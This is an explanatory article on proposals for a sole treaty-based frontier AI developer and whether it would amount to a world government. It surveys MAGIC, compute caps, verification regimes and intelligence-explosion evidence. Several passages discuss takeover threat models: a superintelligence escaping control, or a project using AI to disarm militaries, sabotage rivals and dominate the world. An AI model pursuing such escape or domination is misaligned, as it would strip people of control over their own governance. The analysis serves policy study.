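# A Single International Developer of Frontier AI as a De Facto World Government

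## What a single international AI developer would be, and when it would count as a world government

A single international developer of frontier AI would be an organisation, created by treaty, with the sole legal right to build the world's most capable AI systems. No such organisation exists. The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans, American proposals from 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority, were precursors to the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists it among the ways states might avoid a race to build machines far more intelligent than people. Some people who want to avoid such a race still worry about the proposal, because a body that alone controlled these machines might become able to govern its own members and everyone else, whether or not its founders wanted that.

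### Frontier AI and its builders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that models at the frontier one year were outdated and widely available the next. In late 2026 a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest systems, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. Outsiders cannot say with confidence where the frontier is, because the companies do not release everything they have. For example, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos points out in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026) that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than its best public one.

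Proposals for a sole developer mostly concern AI more advanced than today's systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Some writers use a stricter definition. For example, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also requires that the AI do the work more cheaply than people would. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work.

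The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI does the research that improves AI, and each improved AI does that research better. Such very fast progress is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do. The sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. If progress stays gradual, a sole developer would own a valuable technology that other people could study and prepare for. After an intelligence explosion, it might own something that nobody else could match.

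### Three projects called a "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI". Twelve European states founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory in Geneva, in 1953, and 25 member states now run it. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires CERN to do research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", stay out of military work and make its results generally available. Each member has one vote in the governing council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. CERN's *Our Member States* lists the United States and Japan only as observers, and only for the Large Hadron Collider and its upgrade.

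CERN has no legal monopoly. Its convention requires its laboratories to cooperate with national ones and to try not to duplicate their research, which would make little sense if CERN had a monopoly. Any state could lawfully build a competing collider, so if CERN has few rivals, it is because its machines are expensive.

Projects that borrow CERN's name differ on this point. The most modest version is a shared research laboratory without exclusive rights. Koukoulopoulos, for example, wants Canada and the European Union to provide academic researchers with publicly funded frontier AI, and accepts that public AI cannot prevent private companies from pursuing scientific results. Such a laboratory may even depend on the companies. According to Chatham House, a CERN-like body that studied the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to the models that industry builds. CFG's *Building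 CERN for AI*, a European proposal, would also have the laboratory build trustworthy general-purpose systems.

A coalition laboratory would build frontier systems for one group of countries while other countries continued to build their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of this kind, in which the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies would assemble large computing clusters and train models on the path to AGI. The paper rejects the CERN label for this project on the grounds that frontier AI has much greater implications for national security than earlier scientific megaprojects.

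For one laboratory to be the sole developer of frontier AI, development elsewhere must be prohibited. The clearest example is MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) as the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. They cite CERN as a precedent for concentrating a technology in one place, which is fair, but CERN did so without banning anyone else's work. Some plans fall between a coalition laboratory and a sole developer. Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop their own frontier training would lose AI-related trade.

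One reason for the prohibition, given in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that making one institution safe may be more efficient than making many safe if each additional frontier developer brings large safety and security risks. Another, from Forethought, is that a developer with no close rival could slow down during an intelligence explosion, when even a pause of a few months might be hugely valuable. A laboratory that merely joined the existing competition would provide neither benefit.

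The prohibition also needs a legal boundary, and most proposals use a compute threshold. A developer needs permission to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. Computation is a convenient measure because it requires chips and data centres, which inspectors can find, whereas a new algorithm leaves no such trace. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A fixed threshold would therefore allow increasingly capable models to be trained without permission, so the MAGIC proposal lowers it over time. Each reduction would extend the monopoly to some kinds of training that companies had been doing lawfully.

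A narrower ban is conceivable. One of the papers in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, in particular the ability to do AI research, and should promote useful ones such as forecasting. The paper says it is uncertain whether developers could separate the two technically. If they could, a sole developer would have much less AI development to police.

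In current politics, "CERN for AI" mostly refers to projects that would have no monopoly, so public enthusiasm for one is poor evidence of support for a sole developer. The European Commission has used the term for its own AI infrastructure plans. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos accuse it of diluting the term and call for a real pan-European research centre. The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues on safety grounds that the politically realistic version is a new laboratory trying to catch up with the companies, which would do little to reduce risk. It argues that a pause combined with a merger of all the companies would help but is probably unattainable.

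### Singletons, world states and regulators

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Under this definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

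A world state with a legislature, courts and police would be one of many types of singleton. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine could also be one, even if it enforced only a few background conditions, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. Another of his examples is a moral code that everyone eventually finds it in their interest to follow. All singletons can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve among themselves.

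The word "singleton" is therefore neutral. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could spare the world a ruinous arms race. He also thinks a bad one would lack the correctives that limit the damage from a bad state, since no competitor could overtake it, no neighbour could intervene and its people would have nowhere to emigrate. With good enough surveillance and security technology, it might remain stable forever. That would be an extreme case of lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

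A single global project that carried out all transformative AI development would not necessarily be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) equates the two. A singleton is supreme over its whole domain, whereas a treaty that gave one laboratory the exclusive right to train certain models would leave governments in control of their armies, taxes and borders, at least when it was signed. Something further would have to happen before the laboratory's monopoly made it supreme.

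A regulator is different from a developer. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as issuing nuclear safety standards, supporting peer reviews and inspections, and coordinating help in emergencies, while states adopt and enforce the standards through their own laws. Ho and colleagues separate the two roles in their survey of possible AI institutions. They put standard-setting, compliance monitoring and control of inputs such as chips under rulemaking and enforcement, for which the IAEA is one of their models, and put research and building AI systems under another heading, where CERN appears. A sole developer would combine the two roles, because it or a sister agency would have to make sure that nobody else was building the same kind of AI. The IAEA has never had to police nuclear weapons while building them itself.

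### Three marks of a de facto world government

A de facto world government is a body that in practice can decide major matters for all states, whatever its legal title. Bostrom's definition suggests three marks by which to recognise one:

1. Authority over all states, including those that would rather not obey. This corresponds to his "highest level".
2. The ability to defeat any challenge to its position, whether the challenge comes from a member, an outsider or its own staff.
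3. Effective control over matters beyond AI, such as taxation, territory and the use of force.

Authority is the easiest of these to obtain, and a body can have it without the others. Members of the United Nations have agreed to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which gives the Council authority over nearly every state. But it cannot defeat a challenge from any of its five permanent members, all of which have a veto and nuclear weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has authority without wider control. Ho and colleagues mention that states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, so a government that wants its airlines to fly abroad can hardly ignore ICAO. But ICAO has no say in how that government taxes its citizens or equips its army.

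If every state joined, a sole developer would begin with authority like ICAO's, worldwide but limited to one subject. Whether it acquired the other two marks would depend largely on what its AI could do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a large enough intelligence explosion could give the first project to build AGI a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to allow complete world domination. A body with that advantage could defeat any challenge, and its leaders could extend its control beyond AI whenever they chose.

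Not everyone believes that such an advantage is attainable. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts think espionage would soon eliminate any lead. A project could also be much more powerful than an ordinary agency without being able to dominate the world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns only that a successful global project could become powerful relative to a single signatory state. A group of large members might still be able to control such a project, but a small member alone probably could not, and to that member the project might look much like a government.

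### Where the views part

There are four competing views of a single international AI developer. The first is that it would be a limited safety agency, with a demanding job in a single field. The second, for which Forethought has made the fullest case, is that it might well turn into a world government, and its founders should design it with that in mind. The third is that several developers who can check one another are safer than a single unchecked one. The fourth is that nobody should build superintelligence, whether or not it is under international control.

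People who expect a single developer to be a safety agency and those who expect it to be a world government disagree mainly about how much power advanced AI would confer, and how fast. Those who favor several developers can accept that AI would confer great power quickly and take this as a reason to keep that power dispersed. Supporters of a ban think that people arguing over who should hold the power overlook the possibility that no human institution would hold it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with superintelligence might place itself at the top of a new international hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead.

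Much of the argument is about institutional design. Many plans use weighted voting, in which members have unequal shares of the vote, for example in proportion to what they paid in. Votes may matter less than physical possession of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, since whoever has them and the hardware can run it. It matters nearly as much who writes the model specification, the document that says how the system should behave and whose instructions it follows. The camps also disagree about the danger of mission creep, the gradual growth of an organisation's tasks and powers beyond those it was founded with, and about whether courts or parliaments could restrain a body whose technology they did not understand. A member might want to leave, and a holdout state might refuse from the outset to join or to accept the ban on outside development. The proposal conflicts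 most directly with national sovereignty on the question of what the others could do to such a state, and by what right.

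## The view that it would be a limited safety agency

People who want a sole developer for safety reasons imagine something like a high-security laboratory for a dangerous material, not a government. A treaty would keep everyone else from handling the material. The most detailed plan of this kind is still the MAGIC consortium, proposed in 2023. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, who co-wrote it with two others, has developed the plan further in other papers.

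### How MAGIC would work

Hausenloy and colleagues give the consortium four characteristics. It would have a monopoly on frontier AI development. It would be safety-focused, trying to build powerful systems as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. It would be among the most secure facilities on Earth. It would also be collective, with member states jointly supporting it and sharing what it produced.

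The monopoly would rest on two compute thresholds. A company that trained a model above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would have to accept audits, reporting duties and closer monitoring by the country where it did the training. Members would by default prohibit training above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, and only MAGIC could exceed it.

Members would enforce the ban through companies that rent out computing power. Almost all AI developers use these cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs for business reasons, so a government could order them to refuse any run above the limit without creating a new monitoring system. Members would also check one another's enforcement. Because a developer can buy chips and build its own data centre, members would in the long run also keep a directory of advanced chips. They would restrict exports of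 the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them, both to outsiders and to members that broke the rules. This looked manageable in 2023, when the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate was that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model.

Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them easier to understand and their limits more predictable. If they could prove such a model safe, they would move on to a slightly more capable one. If not, MAGIC would stop building until new evidence or a breakthrough justified a restart. The proposal acknowledges that progress might be slow and that there is little empirical evidence for the hoped-for safer designs. It also warns that a method for getting the same abilities out of a smaller model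 would, if it leaked, let other people make the largest models far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from its own member states.

MAGIC would first share benefits by releasing scientific results from narrow AI, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to give to one more country. Later, if its general-purpose systems proved controllable, members could use them and would divide the economic gains equitably. Any state could join, but not every state could send scientists to the most sensitive work. The proposal acknowledges that openness and security conflict here, and calls for wide participation in the ban but narrow participation in the research.

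*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) gives the consortium more to do. Miotti wrote the first version with Akash Wasil for the 2023 British AI Safety Summit. MAGIC would set and revise both thresholds. A company that wanted to train a model between the two would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a set of procedures for detecting an emergency, raising the alarm, and halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would hold regular drills, and Miotti suggests that one might take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

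### The limit and the frontier

Frontier developers passed the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP long ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit, and that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The hardware for many more runs above the limit already exists. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023.

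Some models above the limit also cannot be recalled. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives Llama-3 70B as an example of a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, several times what MAGIC would have allowed. Meta published the model's weights in 2024, and anyone could download them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Miotti and Wasil published in 2023, prohibits possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. Governments that adopted the draft today with its original limit would therefore have to search for copies on private computers.

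They could instead raise the limit and ban only what lies beyond today's frontier. But the original limit has already become more permissive, because at the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cite, training with 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves roughly what 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP did in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this and concede that a compute threshold may become unworkable as capable models get smaller and cheaper. They propose lowering the threshold gradually, which would have been much easier if nobody had yet passed the initial limit.

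### Why supporters want more than inspection

Under many proposals for AI regulation, auditors examine a model once its developer has finished it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this may be too late, because an advanced system could improve rapidly during training. They want constant oversight and the means to stop a training run. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. This would happen inside a laboratory, possibly before there was a finished product to audit. Miotti adds that a test can reveal only the dangers its designers thought of, and that nobody has a complete list.

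These are good reasons to have somebody present during training with the power to stop it, but a resident inspector in each company could have that power without a monopoly. The case for preferring a monopoly to resident inspectors depends more on competition. Safety work takes time and sometimes makes a system less capable, so a developer that does it properly may lose to one that does not. Miotti points out that the voluntary safety policies of 2023 allowed a company to set aside its own commitments if it judged that a competitor was being reckless. Inspectors can catch a company that breaks the rules, but competition still gives its managers a strong reason to take as much risk as the rules allow, and a sole developer would not face that pressure.

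Supporters also think that one site is easier to protect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, submit to background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they revealed secrets. The paper suggests a neutral location such as Singapore. Its precedent is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and which, according to the paper, the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946. But Soviet spies inside the project passed its secrets to Moscow, which weakens the precedent. A single site would also be the most valuable target in the world. Even so, a single well-guarded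 laboratory would probably leak less than the realistic alternative, which is several companies with similar secrets and ordinary commercial security.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a monopoly would probably make slower progress on AI safety than a variety of research groups and approaches. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would give up some security and control. Their case for a monopoly therefore depends on the damage that other developers could do during the research, not on a monopoly being good at research.

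### Monopoly, non-proliferation and verification compared

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, reach the same idea through the study of arms control. They ask what could restrain states that want AI for military power, and compare three arrangements that governments might set up.

One option is a non-proliferation regime called "NPT+", after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few great powers would keep the technology, agree on norms for its use, prevent its spread and compensate other countries with access to its benefits. Monitoring would be fairly light, because tracking chips across borders is less intrusive than inspecting how a country uses them. The great powers would have reason to agree because they would keep their lead. But they could continue racing one another. The nuclear arms race became less dangerous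 over time because a country that could already retaliate after any attack gained little from another warhead. If every advance in AI keeps bringing a further advantage, the great powers will keep taking risks.

A verification regime would limit what everyone may train, including great powers, and send inspectors to check. It would address dangers that arise during development, which non-proliferation reduces only by keeping the number of developers small. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is not a clear case because nuclear weapons were already a better deterrent than biological weapons, the convention had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.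 Inspectors would also have to detect cheating early enough for other states to stop it before the balance of power shifted. A cap might also keep many competitors close together just below the limit, where each would be tempted to cheat.

Under an international monopoly, one body would control something essential to building advanced AI, most plausibly the supply of advanced chips. Nobody would need to inspect a state's training runs for violations, because the state would lack the hardware for prohibited ones. If the monopoly were far enough ahead, rivals might not even try to catch up. For these reasons, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need less invasive monitoring than a verification regime. They also expect it to put sovereignty at risk. The body might usurp power, or a group of states might capture it and exclude the rest from its benefits. Countries of the Global South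 would hesitate to trust richer ones with it.

They judge non-proliferation the most feasible of the three but say it is too early to know which would work best. The monopoly's main historical model, the 1946 American plan for atomic energy, was never carried out.

Their argument about monitoring applies only partly to MAGIC, which would leave companies in possession of their data centres and rely on cloud providers to monitor their use. MAGIC would therefore combine a monopoly with much of the surveillance that a verification regime requires. That surveillance would have to be extensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the leading laboratories. MAGIC could reduce the surveillance by taking control of the chips, but states and companies would then be giving up far more than the right to train a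 few very large models. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that if even modest AI could help people make biological weapons, a monopoly at the frontier would not remove the need for worldwide verification.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Under that treaty, states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It succeeded, but industry could replace those chemicals with others that did the same job. Nobody yet has a safe substitute for frontier AI, so MAGIC's members would have to ban the existing technology first and hope that their laboratory then invented a replacement.

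### Would it govern?

Supporters deny that this amounts to world government, and they have a strong case on paper. MAGIC's mandate would cover a small part of one industry. Companies could still develop AI for medical imaging, fraud detection and most other purposes. The draft treaty leaves enforcement to each state on its own territory and confirms that states may add their own rules for AI. It does not deal with taxes, borders or elections.

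The consortium would have no army either. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare an AI monopoly to a scientific agency that has custody of nuclear technology but no means of delivering a warhead. Some plans would also keep the laboratory away from political decisions. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would permit very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory. It suggests a separate council for the key political decisions, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and another mechanism to settle disputes.

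MAGIC could not work without the first of the three marks of a de facto world government, authority over all states. A ban that left out one capable country would move the race to that country. Miotti therefore proposes that members use export controls and sanctions to bring in states that stay out, and diplomatic measures to keep them from building smarter-than-human AI in the meantime. This authority would be limited to one subject, but that subject is more central to state power than air safety is, since the draft treaty's ban covers military as well as civilian AI.

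At its founding, MAGIC would lack the second mark, the ability to defeat any challenge. A laboratory in a small neutral country, with guards but no troops, could not resist a great power that wanted to seize or destroy it. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this weakness as an advantage. If the monopoly kept its computers somewhere exposed, each major power could stop it with a conventional strike, and so might be more willing to let it exist. They also describe research into cryptographic keys that would prevent a training run from starting until every major power consented.

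Control over matters beyond AI is harder to rule out. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that MAGIC's later systems could automate a large fraction of the economic tasks that people now do, and that members would have to share out the proceeds. Dividing a large part of the world's income would be much like taxation, whoever does it. The kill switch would also matter more if hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI models, because anyone who could withdraw the models at short notice would have power over those institutions.

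The description "limited safety agency" therefore fits MAGIC in its early years, when it would be studying existing models, and for as long as its work was stalled. It would fit much less well if MAGIC succeeded. Supporters can reply that the consortium is not allowed to proceed until it has proved its systems safe, so the more worrying stage might be decades away. This is a serious reply, but it depends on who decides whether the proof is good enough.

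### What the plan leaves open

The proposals are vague about who would decide when to relax the limit. Miotti says that MAGIC could build powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety, but does not say which leaders or how they would settle a disagreement. Under the draft treaty, the parties would review the limit every year in Geneva, but a future agency would be responsible for adjusting it. The ban may be lifted if the agency finds compelling evidence that it can build superintelligence safely itself. The agency would then be judging its own abilities, and many of its staff would have spent their careers preparing to build superintelligence. The draft contains no voting rule, and the MAGIC paper does not discuss voting.

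It is equally unclear who would command enforcement. Under the draft treaty, governments would report suspected dangerous projects to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries most able to run such a project, both have a veto. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, another plan for centralised control, would give every participating country significant means to monitor and halt dangerous development anywhere in the world. This would prevent any single commander from abusing the power to halt projects, but a country might halt one because it feared a rival and claim to be acting for safety.

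Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. They present MAGIC as one possible scenario, which might grow out of national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries. *Taking control* was more hopeful, and its timetable had most major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit. They did not sign one, and in February 2025 Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) described the discussion of how to enforce such a treaty as only just beginning. Miotti has since shifted his emphasis from the laboratory to the ban. The later *A Narrow Path* aims first to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls on governments to outlaw it now.

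## The view that the sole developer would become a world government

Supporters of MAGIC expect its most powerful systems to come late, if at all. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar start from the possibility that a project builds such systems quickly in *AGI and World Government*, a short note published by Forethought in January 2026 that is closer to work in progress than to a finished paper. Their argument concerns the first project to build AGI, whoever runs it. It applies directly to a sole developer, which would be that project by law for as long as its monopoly held.

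### The argument step by step

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in four steps:

1. If people can make AGI do what they intend, the project that builds it has to choose whose intentions count. The obvious choice is to give its governing board the last word, including where the model specification is unclear or needs changing. The board then controls the AGI and every later system that the project builds.
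2. If the intelligence explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence puts the project so far ahead of everyone else that, unless others check it quickly, it has a decisive strategic advantage.
4. From then on, the project decides what happens to the world.

They give examples of what such a project might do, and call them speculative. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army very quickly, or disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It might manoeuvre other governments into doing what it wanted without force. It might also stop anyone else from developing superintelligence, through sabotage, persuasion or force, and take control of resources in space before others could.

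MacAskill and Hadshar do not predict that a sole developer will become a world government. They think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but whether it would make one project supreme depends on how fast it went, how long it lasted and how far the project could sustain it without outside help, none of which is known yet. They say only that an explosion extreme in all three respects is possible on present evidence, and they think this is reason enough to choose a project's members and voting rules with world government in mind.

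### Companies, governments and coalitions

A company could in principle end up in the same position, but MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely kind of developer to do so. Its home government starts with far more armed force, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes alarmingly powerful. No higher authority can do this to a government's own project. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold what the leading country needs to make chips, until that country gave them access to the model weights.

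Those threats would be weaker against a coalition of governments, which would command more force and leave fewer potential adversaries outside. The coalition could also include all of the few countries that the chip supply chain runs through. Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), names the main companies: NVIDIA in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. If all four countries belonged to the coalition, no outsider could easily cut off its chips.

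However, a coalition's armed forces belong to its members, who can use them jointly to dominate outsiders, but the project cannot use them to dominate the members. A laboratory director who defied all the founding governments in the project's first year would be in much the same position as a chief executive who defied Washington. The reasons for thinking a coalition most likely to rule are therefore reasons to expect its members to rule everyone else jointly, at least until the project's AI becomes stronger than the members' own forces. If every state joined, there would be no outsiders, and the question would be whether the project could become stronger than its members.

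### Who instructs the AI

The claim that the board would control the AI assumes that alignment succeeds, meaning that people can make AGI pursue the goals they intend. Even then, the founders could choose a different arrangement. For example, a treaty could fix the model specification and require the members' parliaments to ratify any change, so that the board could not simply order the AI to obey it. But no specification covers every case, and a system far more capable than people would keep encountering situations that the specification's drafters did not foresee. Somebody would have to decide those cases, often faster than a parliament could. The founders can influence who decides and how much discretion they have, but they probably cannot avoid giving a fairly small group the final say on some important matters.

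### How fast AI is progressing

An intelligence explosion should first appear as accelerating progress at the companies that already use AI for research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

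The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons' lengths in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Steady doubling is also consistent with no intelligence explosion, because in an explosion the doubling time would keep getting shorter.

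A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for such an acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the previous pace if it includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders cannot fully assess the finding because Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

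By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that in November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be substantial yet only keep progress steady as the remaining problems got harder.

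In its timelines update of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings at Anthropic similarly and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

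Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are wrong because they are based on tidy test problems rather than real work. Naam compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on AI's 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. An estimate based on benchmarks put this horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes implied by Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The comparison uses little if any data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

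Poor judgement could explain part of this gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model on coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. An intelligence explosion would probably require AI that can choose research directions well.

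So far there is good evidence of a speed-up at one leading developer, but none that an intelligence explosion is under way. A rapid step from AGI to superintelligence is likely enough that the founders of a sole developer should plan for it, though these measurements are also consistent with giving it low odds.

### What a monopoly does to a lead

MacAskill and Hadshar's argument relies on an intelligence explosion to put the first project too far ahead for rivals to catch up. A legal monopoly could have part of the same effect even at an ordinary pace of progress, because it would stop rivals from advancing.

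Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every *d* months. A developer that is *t* months ahead can then complete tasks 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long as its nearest rival can. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a seven-month lead lets it complete tasks about 3.8 times as long. In open competition that ratio stays constant, because the rival advances at the same rate. But suppose a treaty freezes every rival at the current frontier for two years while the sole developer continues. Even if the sole developer started level with its rivals, it would end the two years able to complete tasks about 100 times as long as they could.

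| Illustrative case | Doubling time | Lead | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | 3.6 months | 7 months | about 3.8 |
| Rivals frozen, sole developer keeps today's pace | 3.6 months | 24 months | about 100 |
| Rivals frozen, sole developer at half the pace | 7.2 months | 24 months | about 10 |
| Rivals frozen, one doubling a year | 12 months | 24 months | 4 |

If every developer started with AI that could do 27 hours of a skilled person's work, or three to four working days, the rivals would still be at that level after a two-year freeze. At today's pace, the sole developer would by then have AI that could do about 2,700 hours of work, which is well over a year in a full-time job. Slower progress may be more realistic, since a sole developer would stop to check its systems and would have no competitor to hurry it. But even if the length of work its AI could do doubled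 only once a year, the freeze would produce a slightly larger gap than a seven-month lead does today.

The calculation assumes that the freeze is complete and that the sole developer does not share its models. But companies could find better algorithms without exceeding a compute threshold, and members might receive each new model as soon as it was ready. The result is also sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time were up to 10% shorter or longer, the two-year factor at the current pace could be anywhere from about 67 to 170.

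A hundredfold advantage in task length does not amount to a hundredfold advantage in power. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability, unlike thermometers, lack units of constant size. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A jump from one-minute tasks to 100-minute tasks might have little military value, while a jump from three-day tasks to tasks longer than a year might allow a model to design a new weapon, or only to write better accounting software.

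Time horizons are also a poor guide to military power because they describe tasks that a model completes half the time. A plan for disarming a nuclear power would be worthless if it had only an even chance of working. Rivals that kept most of the world's chips could also run many more copies of an older model, which for some purposes might make up for its being less capable. The calculation therefore supports the conclusion that a monopoly could create a large and growing gap in capability even without an intelligence explosion, but not that the gap would let its owner rule anyone.

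### Would the lead be decisive?

James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House volume, doubts that any lead in AI would be decisive, partly because ideas take time to become weapons. If an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, somebody would still have to build the factories, and an army would then have to reorganise itself around the new weapon. This involves thousands of small decisions by people with different aims and knowledge, and Fearon does not think that greater intelligence removes the difficulty. Karl Mueller, another contributor, assumes that integrating AGI widely into major economies and armed forces would take more than a few years.

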